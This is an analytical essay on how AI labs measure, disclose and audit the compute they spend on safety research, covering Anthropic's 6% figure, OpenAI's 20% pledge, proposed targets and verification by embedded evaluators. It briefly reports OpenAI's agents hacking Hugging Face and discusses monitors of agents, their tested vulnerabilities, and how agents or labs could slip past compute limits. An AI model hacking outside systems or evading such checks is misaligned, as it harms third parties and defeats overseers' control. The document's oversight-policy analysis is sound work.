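A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Better models have lower perplexity. Unlike a compute total, perplexity would reflect a more efficient way to pretrain.

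Kaplan published Anthropic's figures for this measure and offered to work with OpenAI on it, but argued that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For example, a lab that had to keep its perplexity above some limit could leave old forum posts out of the training data. The model would predict forum posts less well, which would raise its average perplexity, but it might program just as well. Kaplan also warned that the measure would lead labs to use more reinforcement learning, which improves a model without counting against the limit.

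Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning is sound, even though he speaks for Anthropic, which would have to obey any such limit and had already proposed compute as its own measure. The objection is a good reason to publish a breakdown of R&D compute alongside perplexity.

### What a lab would have to publish with the share

Four more figures would let a reader use a safety share as evidence about pace:

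| Figure | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| R&D compute as a multiple of its level in a fixed earlier month | Whether a steady share conceals growth |
| The split between final training runs, experiments and internal inference | How much compute is testing new ideas |
| The number of R&D staff, and how much AI speeds them up | How much of the pace comes from labour |
| Scores on a fixed set of capability tests, including for unreleased models | Whether the extra resources produced faster progress |

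Knowing how much R&D compute grew would do most to settle the disagreement between METR and Tadepalli. If Anthropic's R&D compute grew about fourfold between October 2025 and October 2026, it stayed close to the old trend and explains little of the acceleration. If it grew about 6.7-fold, it was 67% above the trend, as Tadepalli's account requires. A lab should report this growth in H100-equivalents or another physical unit, because a multiple in dollars would also reflect changes in price.

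The split is necessary because Greenblatt's formula applies to experiments. If one enormous training run doubled a lab's R&D compute for a month, the lab's capacity to test ideas would not double. Internal inference needs its own line because the chips that agents use to write code and propose experiments are supplying labour. Counting those chips as experiment compute would attribute labour's contribution to the wrong input.

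Labour is the hardest to measure. Staff are easy to count, but estimates of AI's effect depend on the question a lab asks its employees. "How much longer would last week's work have taken without AI?" will usually produce a higher number than Greenblatt's question about working faster at everything, because people with AI take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Greenblatt asks labs to publish the exact wording of their surveys and explain how seriously they take the answers. Even a vague number would be useful if the lab asked the same question every quarter.

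Test scores are the most direct evidence of pace, but they become less reliable as models approach the maximum score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The compute figures have no maximum, so they will matter more as the tests become less useful.

None of the four figures would reveal the absolute amount of compute a lab uses for R&D. Anthropic also has less to keep secret than a private company would, since its competitors can already read its quarterly compute bill in the securities filing.

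## Judging a lab's priorities from its safety share

Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes Anthropic as a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity. For such a company, 6% of R&D compute can look like very little safety research. But concluding from the 6% that safety is a low priority requires three premises:

1. The way a lab divides its compute shows how it divides its effort.
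2. Safety research needs about as much compute as capabilities research for the same effort.
3. The lab has classified its jobs fairly.

The premise about equal need for compute is the weakest, and Anthropic disputes it directly.

### Staff, money and compute

A lab's effort includes people as well as chips. If half of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter went to R&D, chips made up about three quarters of the combined cost of staff and R&D compute. Safety's share of that combined cost would then be:

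safety's share of spending = 0.75 × 6% + 0.25 × safety's share of staff costs

| Safety's share of staff costs | Safety's share of spending |
|---|---|
| 6% | 6% |
| 20% | 9.5% |
| 40% | 14.5% |
| 100% | 29.5% |

Even a lab with a fifth of its payroll in safety would spend less than 10% of its combined compute and staff budget on safety. Chips cost so much that a large safety staff can't easily turn a small compute share into a large share of spending. The compute share is therefore a fairly good measure of a lab's safety effort in terms of money.

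Salaries may understate what the best researchers contribute. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that people still have an advantage in choosing which problems matter and which results to trust. A lab that assigned the researchers with the best judgment to safety would give up something valuable, but this would barely show in its payroll or compute records. Chan and colleagues propose tracking how researchers allocate their time, which would capture some of what the lab gives up. Counting safety staff would be an easier start, but the count will become less informative as agents take over more of the work.

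### Whether safety research needs less compute

Anthropic mainly objects that safety research often needs far less compute than training a frontier model. In its experiment on supervising a stronger model with a weaker one, for example, the agents used about $18,000 of compute. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost $140 million at $2 an hour, or about as much as 7,800 such experiments.

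A frontier training run is the largest job a lab does, and most capabilities projects are much smaller, so it would be fairer to compare safety experiments with capabilities experiments. If large training runs took 40 of a lab's 100 units of R&D compute and safety research took 6, safety would have 10% of the remaining compute, which is higher than 6% but still small.

An $18,000 experiment also can't be typical of Anthropic's safety research. If R&D took half of the company's average weekly compute bill in the third quarter, 6% of R&D's half was about $23 million. That would pay for almost 1,300 such experiments every week. Anthropic probably didn't run that many, so some of its safety work must use much more compute.

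Experiments that use little compute can also leave open the most important question, which is whether a safety technique works on a frontier model. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic deploys. Researchers eventually have to try a technique on a frontier model, which takes frontier amounts of compute. A small safety share might therefore mean that the research needs little compute, or that researchers have had to limit themselves to small experiments.

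In the same essay, Anthropic argued that compute matters a great deal to research. It wrote that "large-scale research progress is mostly a function of tools and resources", because these determine how many experiments a lab can run and how quickly. Anthropic was writing about AI research in general, but if this also holds for safety research, fewer chips mean slower progress there.

### How automation changes the objection

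AI agents will probably increase the compute that safety research uses, because they make researchers more productive, and more productive researchers have more ideas to test. Tadepalli makes this argument about R&D in general. A safety team with ten promising methods and enough chips to test two is limited by compute, as any other team would be.

AI agents would raise the amount of compute that safety needs, but not necessarily its share, because they help capabilities researchers too. The share rises if safety starts with more researchers per unit of compute than the rest of the lab. For example, a lab might have 200 safety researchers who use 6 units of compute and 800 other researchers who use 94. If each researcher's agents use another 0.02 units, safety's total rises to 10 and everyone else's to 110, so safety's share rises from 6% to 8.3%.

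Labs also justify automating research partly by its possible benefits for safety. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives this as one reason for building an automated AI researcher, which "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Those benefits depend on how much compute the lab gives to agents working on safety. If a lab makes this argument and its safety share stays flat while agents take over its research, the lab should explain why.

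I think Anthropic's objection is a good reason not to treat the 6% of compute spent on safety as a direct measure of concern about safety. It is a less persuasive reason to ignore the figure, and it will become weaker as agents do more of the research.

### Efficiency and amounts

Anthropic also objects that a lab can lower its safety share by becoming more efficient. Suppose engineers at Larsen and Dean's example company found a way to run a safeguard classifier on half as many chips while catching just as much misuse. The company's safety share, if it includes classifiers, would fall from 11.1% to 8.6%.

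This is a sound reason not to reward a lab for using more chips. But it doesn't explain the 6%, because Anthropic left safeguard classifiers out of that figure. Efficiency could still affect the research it did count, for example if a team found a way to test models for deception with less compute. But in a lab short of chips, the team could use the compute it saved to run more tests. The share would fall only if the lab gave that compute to someone else.

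A steady share of a growing total also means more compute for safety each year. Whether that is progress depends on how quickly safety problems grow. Gan assumes that safety knowledge grows with safety's share of compute rather than with the amount of compute. That would be reasonable if each more capable model brought harder safety problems. If old results carry over to new models, the amount matters more, and a steady 6% is less worrying.

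### What scarcity reveals

According to Gan, Anthropic says in its securities filing that its compute is "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use, and that demand has historically exceeded capacity. Anthropic could therefore have given safety researchers more chips in July by giving fewer to other uses.

A lab chooses how to split its compute, but the split doesn't show whether its safety researchers wanted more. One lab might grant every request from its safety teams and have a safety share of 6%. Another might refuse half of them and still have a share of 12%, because its safety teams have more ideas that need compute. The first lab seems to give safety a higher priority, despite its lower share.

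A lab could address this by publishing the share of requested compute that its safety teams received, alongside the same figure for its capabilities teams. Teams might inflate their requests once they knew the lab would publish these figures. Waiting times would be harder to inflate. If safety jobs wait three days for chips while capabilities jobs wait three hours, that shows the lab values capabilities work more.

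A lab might also defend a low share by promising to do more safety research later, when models are more dangerous. In Gan's simulations, it's better to spend more of the safety compute early, at least when that compute comes from customers, because knowledge gained early reduces the danger in every later month. In one scenario, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. These numbers aren't a forecast, because they follow from assumptions about how well safety research works, but the reason for starting early doesn't depend on their exact values.

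EconoTimes reports that Anthropic discussed reserving resources for safety work as a way to pace development. The company evidently thinks the amount of compute spent on safety matters, even if it doesn't want readers to judge its whole effort by safety's share.

### Whether the classification is fair

Anthropic's rule gives no credit for mixed-purpose work, so a low safety share is weaker evidence that safety is a low priority. But a lab that reported 6% would reach 25% only if it counted another 19% of its R&D compute, about a fifth of the remainder, as safety, and all of that would have to be mixed work. This is possible, since training a model to follow instructions is mixed work and can take a lot of compute. A lab that wants readers to believe it did that much mixed work should publish the amount.

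### Judging by results

Results are the most important evidence about safety, but they are weaker evidence about a lab's priorities. A lab can try hard and fail because the problem is difficult, or do very little and have no accidents for a year.

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* defines success for the company by five goals, the first of which is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that readers shouldn't take the company's progress on faith, and she lists among its achievements that defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. Finding these flaws could prevent a lot of harm, but it doesn't show that Claude itself is safe, and most of the compute used to find them would probably count as serving customers.

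A lab's sacrifices when safety and speed conflict are better evidence of its priorities than its safety share. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, described how the company was slowing some of its training and strengthening its safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Such a delay is expensive for a company with impatient investors.

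Such a pause would raise a lab's safety share even if its safety research didn't grow. If a lab with 6 units of safety work stopped 40 of its other 94 units and left those chips idle, its share would rise to 10%. Outsiders would also have to trust the lab's stated reasons for pausing. 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that some commenters suspect labs could use safety as an excuse for pausing training runs that were performing badly.

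### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. According to Gan, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to superintelligence alignment over four years.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to using 20%.

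In a 2024 letter, OpenAI wrote that its commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company, not just one team, and that it was still keeping that commitment. I find this hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which introduced the pledge together with the new team and its specific research problem. The broader description also makes the pledge easier to keep, because a general safety effort can include much more than research on superintelligence.

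The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still meet the pledge. But outsiders can't tell whether it will unless OpenAI publishes how much compute it had secured in 2023, how much it has used for safety since, and what it counts as safety.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounds, because it was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by 2023. If the company's compute has tripled every year since, as Epoch AI estimates its spending has, OpenAI had 27 times as much by July 2026. A fifth of the 2023 amount would be 0.7% of the 2026 total. The percentage would be higher if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

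### A third of research budgets

According to Gan, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 that at least a third of the money spent on AI R&D should go to safety and ethical use. This share includes salaries because it measures money rather than compute. It also covers more kinds of work than Anthropic's figure, since a project on preventing discrimination in hiring could count as ethical use without being safety research in Anthropic's sense.

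Under the cost assumptions above, a lab that put only 6% of its R&D compute into safety could not spend a third of its budget on it. Even if every employee worked on safety, the share would reach only 29.5%. If R&D took 40% of Anthropic's compute bill instead of half, Anthropic could reach a third, but only if almost everyone at the company worked on safety. Anthropic would therefore probably fall well short of a third on its strict count. It could come closer if mixed-purpose work and ethical use make up a large part of its research.

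### The proposal for 25%

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 19 November 2026, calls for labs to commit to spending 25% of their compute on safety by the time their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Labs would then increase that share as models improve further.

The 25% figure comes from nuclear power. ptd cites evidence that, at the low end, safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of a nuclear plant's capital costs, and takes the midpoint of that range.

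The proposal sets its capability level by comparing the damage from two disasters. ptd estimates that Chernobyl caused $700 billion in damage and that the most harmful AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, caused $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack scored 169, and the proposal assumes that the danger doubles with every 5 points. If the hack cost $4.5 billion, Chernobyl cost about 156 times as much, which is 7.3 doublings, or 36 points. Adding 36 to 169 gives a capability level of 205.

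ptd admits that the assumption about danger is heavily simplified. The range of damage estimates alone would move the threshold between about 203 and 208. The AI Futures Project's model puts AI that outperforms top human experts at about 210, so on the same assumption the commitment would start only one doubling of danger before that point.

The comparison with nuclear plants has another weakness. Much of a plant's safety spending goes on equipment that protects it while it runs, such as containment buildings and backup cooling. The closest equivalents at an AI lab are monitors and safeguard classifiers, which Anthropic's 6% excludes. The analogy therefore better supports spending a quarter of a lab's total costs on protection than using a quarter of its R&D compute for safety research.

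ptd calls the 25% "obviously, not enough" and wants it mainly as a precedent. The phrase "25% compute for safety" also leaves open whether it means a quarter of all compute or of R&D compute.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests the same percentage as one of several options, but clearly as a share of all compute. Labs would use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for "transparent safety". At most 5% would remain for everything else, so safety would receive at least 83% of the compute not used to serve customers.

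### Comparing the percentages

The table applies each percentage to an imaginary lab with 100 units of compute, 50 of them for R&D. Its compute has tripled in each of the past three years.

| Figure or proposal | What counts | Share of what | Safety compute at this lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's July figure, 6% | Safety research | R&D compute | 3 units |
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge, 20% | Safety efforts across the company | Compute secured three years ago | 0.7 units |
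| The 2024 call for a third | Safety and ethical use | R&D budget | 16.7 units, if chips and staff costs are divided alike |
| The November proposal, 25% | Safety | Either R&D compute or all compute | 12.5 or 25 units |
| The plan with 70% for customers, 25% | Transparent safety | All compute | 25 units |

At this lab, a promise of 20% requires less than a quarter of the compute that a share of 6% does, so ranking the two by percentage alone would give the wrong order. The two proposals of 25% could also differ by a factor of two in the compute they require.

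The rows in the table still aren't directly comparable, because they define safety work differently. OpenAI's wording could include monitoring, Anthropic's excludes safeguard classifiers, and "ethical use" is broader than either. The time periods also differ, since Anthropic measured one week and OpenAI promised an amount over four years.

### What other labs have published

Another 20% figure from OpenAI is for monitoring, though it is easy to mistake for a safety share. In August, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers, according to Constantin. 刘 specifies that this is a percentage of the inference compute being monitored and varies considerably between tasks. OpenAI requires the monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools, and it wants an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious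 activity.

If such work took 30 of a lab's 100 units of R&D compute, the monitors would use another 6 units, or 5.7% of the new total. This happens to be close to Anthropic's 6%, but it measures compute used to monitor models, not compute used for research into making them safe. OpenAI could use no compute for safety research and still report a 20% monitoring overhead.

OpenAI's September post on research acceleration describes how much its researchers use agents, how much code they contribute and how many experiments they run. These figures are closer to Anthropic's measure of AI-led research than to its measure of compute.

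As far as I know, Google DeepMind and Meta haven't published a comparable share either. On 10 November, Lifland was still proposing regular compute disclosures as a first step towards pacing, which suggests they weren't yet normal practice. Without a second lab's figure, readers can't tell whether 6% is high or low for the industry. A lab that publishes nothing also avoids being criticised for a low number, so it would be a mistake to treat Anthropic's 6% as worse than publishing no figure.

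### Reactions to the 6%

The compute figure has drawn little direct comment. News outlets mostly reported it with Anthropic's caveats, which remain the main published defence of the number. People who want labs to do more have generally proposed higher targets without discussing Anthropic's figure.

The broader debate about Anthropic's priorities has been much louder. Nolan reports a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with a "relatively strong (but I think still inadequate) safety culture" and argues that a lab can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation requires.

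Mowshowitz's distinction also applies to the 6%. Figures from other labs could show whether Anthropic does more safety research than its competitors, but not whether it does enough, which depends on how hard the safety problems are. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's approach looks good if those problems mostly require careful operation and real concern for safety, and grim for everyone if they require much more.

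## Checking a lab's figures from outside

Anthropic calculated the 6% from its own records, using its own rules, and nobody outside the company has confirmed it. To trust the number, outsiders would need an independent check that Anthropic counted all its R&D compute and put the right jobs in the safety category.

In September Anthropic had only a plan for outside checks. It meant to embed evaluators from several organisations, who would monitor the compute split, verify its safety practices and report incidents.

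### What has happened to the evaluator plan

The first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published the day after the measurements, lists the planned work as attacking models to find their weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. None of these tasks involves checking compute records. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture itself, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

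METR followed on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and has begun talks with Hugging Face, one of the firms that OpenAI's agents hacked in July.

METR's terms with Anthropic have improved since *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, though it cut nothing. Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings, but it can still require redactions within categories set in advance, and EconoTimes notes that Anthropic decides what belongs in them.

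That exception could matter a lot for compute, because Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives "compute or training information" as an example of what the company considers commercially sensitive. METR's staff might therefore check the safety share thoroughly but be unable to publish their evidence.

Redactions have varied in how much they hide. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic made five redactions, which METR thought took little away from the public's understanding of the risk. But the redactions in METR's November assessment covered most of its best evidence, and Anthropic had dropped the planned check of its compute split. METR began that assessment in August, before the new arrangement, so it isn't a fair test of what the embedded staff can do. Still, by early December no evaluator seems to have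 published a check of the 6% figure.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants, and METR is too close to the companies it evaluates. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks the rules that accountants follow would probably force METR to withdraw from auditing Anthropic.

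METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that it relies on donations and accepts no payment from labs, though they let it use their models for free in its evaluations, research and engineering. It has also disagreed with Anthropic publicly, for example by concluding that the company's July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

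Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic could end the compute check because METR was there by invitation. METR could then tell the public, which has some value, but it couldn't demand the records. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to government bank examiners, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

A law could remove this weakness. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support the evaluators' funding, access and independence. For compute, the most useful provision would be a right to see the complete log, with the company unable to revoke that right when a result was inconvenient.

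More organisations may take on this work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes the group's preparations to do so. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model miss dangers that arise earlier in development. Outsiders can learn even less from a finished model about how its developer divided its compute.

### The two things an auditor must confirm

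For the verified disclosures Lifland proposes, an auditor has to confirm that the company is using the compute the auditor can see for the purposes it claims, and that it isn't using other compute outside the auditor's view.

Lifland argues that nearly every plan for pacing needs both checks, even if the plan never mentions compute. Suppose a lab promises to wait two months before its researchers use a new model. An auditor could inspect one data centre and find no sign of the model, but the lab could be running it in another data centre that the auditor didn't know about. The same problem applies to a promise to monitor every agent. Lifland holds these views with medium confidence, and the argument is weaker for plans that switch the chips off.

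For a safety share, checking that compute is classified correctly matters more than checking that all of it is counted. Larsen and Dean's example company, with 4 units of safety research and 64 of capabilities R&D, has a safety share of 5.9%. If 2 of the 4 safety units were really capabilities research, the true share would be 2.9%. If the company instead had 2 uncounted units of capabilities research, the true share would be 4 out of 70, or 5.7%.

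An auditor verifying only a safety share should therefore spend most of their time checking the jobs labelled as safety. An auditor verifying a limit on capabilities research can't do this, because leaving 2 units of that research uncounted hides as much of it as mislabelling 2 units.

To check for uncounted compute, someone has to compare the log with records the lab's researchers don't control, such as chip purchases, cloud contracts and electricity bills. Outsiders can do this only roughly. For example, Epoch AI could say only that Anthropic had the equivalent of at least a million H100s at the end of 2025. An auditor with access to the contracts could be much more accurate.

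Researchers are also developing technical checks. FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, describes several in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), its account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers. One is recomputation, in which a checker reruns part of a job to see whether the result matches the record. Another is the zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Sensors outside the chips could provide evidence that doesn't depend on the lab's software.

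In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, writes that tools for verifying AI workloads aren't ready to deploy. IFP recommends that government and industry form a consortium to build them, with hardware for testing and eventually a fully verifiable data centre. Two countries that distrust each other may need such tools, but an auditor with an employee's access to one company can start with its logs and invoices.

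### What a lab would publish

Larsen and Dean suggest a fortnightly report that would give the split and the chip-conversion ratios, and explain how the company made the estimate and how the auditor checked it. The report would also list possible mistakes and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and estimate the error rate.

The random sample of about 30 non-capabilities projects, weighted by compute, is more powerful than it may seem. If a fraction *m* of the compute in this category is really capabilities research, the chance that 30 independent draws include at least one mislabelled project is 1 − (1 − *m*)^30:

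| Fraction of the category that is mislabelled | Chance that the sample includes a mislabelled project |
|---|---|
| 2% | 45% |
| 5% | 79% |
| 10% | 96% |
| 25% | More than 99.9% |

If all 30 projects are genuine, a reader can be about 95% confident that less than a tenth of the category is mislabelled. Removing a tenth of the 4 units would lower the example company's safety share from 5.9% to 5.3%, which would hardly change anyone's opinion of the company.

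This only works if readers can recognise a mislabelled project from its description. A sentence such as "we studied how models represent uncertainty" could describe pure safety research or a way to improve a product. The auditor should therefore draw the sample and compare each description with the code and data behind it. Rerunning the lab's classifier on the sample would be a weaker check, because it could repeat the original mistakes.

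### Using SB 53 to penalise false reports

Larsen and Dean want companies to publish these reports somewhere that misreporting has consequences. They would start with SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The law prohibits materially false statements about a company's compliance with its framework. A lab that promised accurate compute reports in its framework could therefore face a penalty for publishing false ones.

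The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on compute every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Companies also write their own frameworks, so this approach doesn't require a lab to promise compute reports. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic whose complaints Mowshowitz relays, objects that the company's compliance framework has no binding rules about using models internally. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

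Larsen and Dean accept that SB 53 is only a starting point. They want the reports to be made as soon as possible in financial disclosures, or under a regulation strong enough to deter violations. Financial disclosures would suit Anthropic well, because its securities filing already reports what it spends on compute. Investors can sue over false statements in such filings. Anthropic wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone is no longer enough and that governments need to do more.

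Even a modest penalty might make a lab's figures more accurate. Larsen and Dean expect that a chief executive and board who had to sign a report would order many more internal checks to be sure they weren't lying.

### How honest companies can get the figures wrong

A lab's figure can be false even if its executives are honest. Staff can mislabel work, especially when a project has more than one purpose. A company can leave out compute because a supplier or partner keeps the records. Employees can also mislead their managers.

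The figure may also become less reliable once a chief executive promises to raise it, because staff then have a reason to classify doubtful jobs in whatever way raises it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, says that a measure becomes less accurate when people use it as a target. Kaplan had a similar worry, that labs would game a limit on pretraining loss.

Larsen and Dean recommend that companies state in each report that they aren't misclassifying capabilities work or leaving out compute. A specific statement is easier to disprove than a percentage, and harder for an executive to sign without asking questions.

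### What an error of 6% would mean

Larsen and Dean consider their basic procedure too weak to verify a slowdown, because a company under a limit would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even then. This figure is unrelated to Anthropic's 6% safety share.

Their summary of the claim doesn't specify what the 6% is a percentage of. It most naturally means 6% of all the company's compute, since the example disclosure expresses every category that way and the audit is supposed to limit how much capabilities research could go unnoticed. The table compares this reading with two others, assuming that auditors know the total R&D compute (68 units) and that errors only move work between the two R&D categories.

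| What the 6% is a percentage of | Capabilities R&D, reported as 64 | Safety research, reported as 4 | Safety share of R&D, reported as 5.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute | 58 to 68 | 0 to 10 | 0% to 14.7% |
| Capabilities R&D | 60.2 to 67.8 | 0.2 to 7.8 | 0.2% to 11.5% |
| Safety research | 63.8 to 64.2 | 3.8 to 4.2 | 5.5% to 6.2% |

The ranges in the last row are narrow because 6% of the 4 safety units is only 0.24 units.

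An error of 6 units, or 6% of all compute, is tolerable for the capabilities figure. If a company claimed to have halved its capabilities research from 64 units to 32 and the true figure were 38, it would still have made a large cut. But the same error is bigger than the whole safety category, so the company could do no safety research and still pass the audit. Even if the 6% refers only to capabilities R&D, the error could be nearly as large as the safety category.

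Auditors would have to keep the error below 0.68 units to measure the 5.9% share to within one percentage point. That is about nine times as precise as an error margin of 6% of all compute. With a larger error, a reader couldn't tell whether a lab at 6% did less safety research than a lab at 9%, or whether a lab's own rise from 6% to 9% was real.

Auditors can probably reach that precision for safety because they can examine the 4 units directly, starting with the largest jobs, rather than subtracting everything else from the total. The random sample of 30 projects already limits the likely overstatement to about 0.4 units. A lab should therefore publish a separate error estimate for its safety share instead of relying on one for the whole disclosure.

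Larsen and Dean's 6% is also an estimate of what auditing could achieve, and a trial at a real company would be better evidence. METR has run comparable trials on systems that monitor agents. One of its staff spent three weeks testing Anthropic's in March, and a pair from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI in October. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Auditors could test a compute log similarly, by adding jobs whose purpose they know and counting how many the lab's process misclassifies.

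### Confidentiality and customer privacy

A full compute log would be valuable to a competitor because it records the code and data behind each research job. Auditors would need strong security to hold it, since attackers target them too. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Auditors could reduce the risk by working on the lab's own computers and taking away only their conclusions.

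An auditor can check the log without the public seeing it. Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but not essential, because an auditor could report privately to a regulator. For Anthropic's July figure, secrecy is a weak reason to refuse even a check with published results, because the company has already published the 6%. An auditor who wrote "we examined the records and found between 5% and 7%" would tell competitors almost nothing new. But readers would have to trust the auditor's judgment without seeing the evidence, so the auditor's independence would matter more.

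Customer privacy is a smaller problem for a safety share than for a full disclosure. Compute used for customers' conversations belongs in neither the safety total nor R&D compute, unless the lab trains on them. An auditor can mostly count the chip-hours without reading what anyone wrote. Confirming that all the traffic labelled as customer use is labelled correctly might require reading some of it, which is impossible when the lab has agreed not to keep a customer's data.

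### Cost and timing

Checking can be expensive, but labs can afford it. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack used $400,000 worth of tokens, which OpenAI paid for. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. If Anthropic spreads its $1 billion evenly, it will spend $200 million a year, or about 0.5% of its compute bill at the third-quarter rate.

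Finding qualified people whom the lab doesn't pay is harder. METR secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, but it has many other projects. Stan also reports that California passed SB 813, a bill to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028, which is late for a company that wants its figures checked now.

Checking a report every two weeks would also require evaluators to work much faster than they have so far. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed took eleven weeks, enough time for five such reports to come due. A lab could instead publish unaudited figures every two weeks and have auditors check a full quarter at a time, much as public companies have their annual accounts audited. Auditors could then examine large training runs from start to finish, and the lab would have to correct any wrong figures publicly.

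## Using compute shares as limits

A government could set a legal limit on an audited compute share, and labs that had agreed to slow down could use audited shares to hold each other to the agreement. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's September post discussed reserving compute for safety work and limiting the share available to AI research agents. Anthropic offered both as examples, not as commitments.

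### Reserving compute and restricting agents

A reserve would guarantee safety researchers a minimum share of the chips. It might have protected OpenAI's Superalignment team, whose requests for compute OpenAI reportedly refused. But a reserve of ordinary size would hardly slow a lab down. Greenblatt's formula, with an exponent of 0.45 for compute, implies that a lab giving safety 6% of its R&D compute would have to raise that share to about 80% to halve the pace of its capabilities research.

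A badly designed reserve could also waste chips. Suppose safety must receive 10% of R&D compute every week, and a large training run raises the total from 100 units to 150. The minimum for safety rises from 10 units to 15, even though the safety researchers have no more experiments ready than the week before. The lab would have to leave chips idle or invent work for them. Setting the minimum as an average over a quarter would avoid most of this waste.

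Limiting agents is a more direct response to the fear that AI will speed up its own development, but an agent can direct a lot of computing while using very little itself. In Larsen and Dean's sample log, 45 chip-hours of internal inference could have launched a job that used 12,400. A limit that counted only the inference would let agents run nearly all of a lab's experiments. Counting both would make the limit much tighter, but a lab might avoid it by having an employee approve each job and calling the job human-led.

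Better models would also loosen a limit on agents' share of compute. If next year's model can do the same research with half as many tokens, the same share produces twice as much research. The limit would then allow more work by agents that are more capable and therefore probably harder to oversee.

### Moving compute away from capabilities research

Larsen and Dean would limit capabilities research itself, whether people or agents carry it out. A lab would move compute from capabilities R&D to customers, safeguard classifiers and research that doesn't make models more capable. They illustrate this with the same imaginary company before and after the change:

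| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The 1% is inferred from Larsen and Dean's total of 20% for everything that feeds capabilities. If all the non-capabilities R&D is safety research, safety's share of the company's R&D compute rises from 5.9% to 37%. Part of that increase comes from safety research getting 2.75 times as much compute, and the rest comes from the smaller R&D total.

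With the same staff and the same total compute, the new pace of algorithmic progress would be:

(19 ÷ 64)^0.45 = 0.58

Cutting capabilities compute by 70% leaves the company with 58% of its old pace. The pace falls by less than the compute because the company would drop its least promising experiments first. With Greenblatt's alternative exponents of 0.3 and 0.7, the company would keep 69% and 43% of its pace, respectively.

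Holding labour fixed is generous, because the capabilities category includes the agents that write code for experiments. If losing some of those agents reduced effective labour by a third, the pace would fall to about 46%. Better agents would raise the pace, but researchers would have to become 2.7 times as productive to make up for the lost chips. That could plausibly happen if models keep improving quickly.

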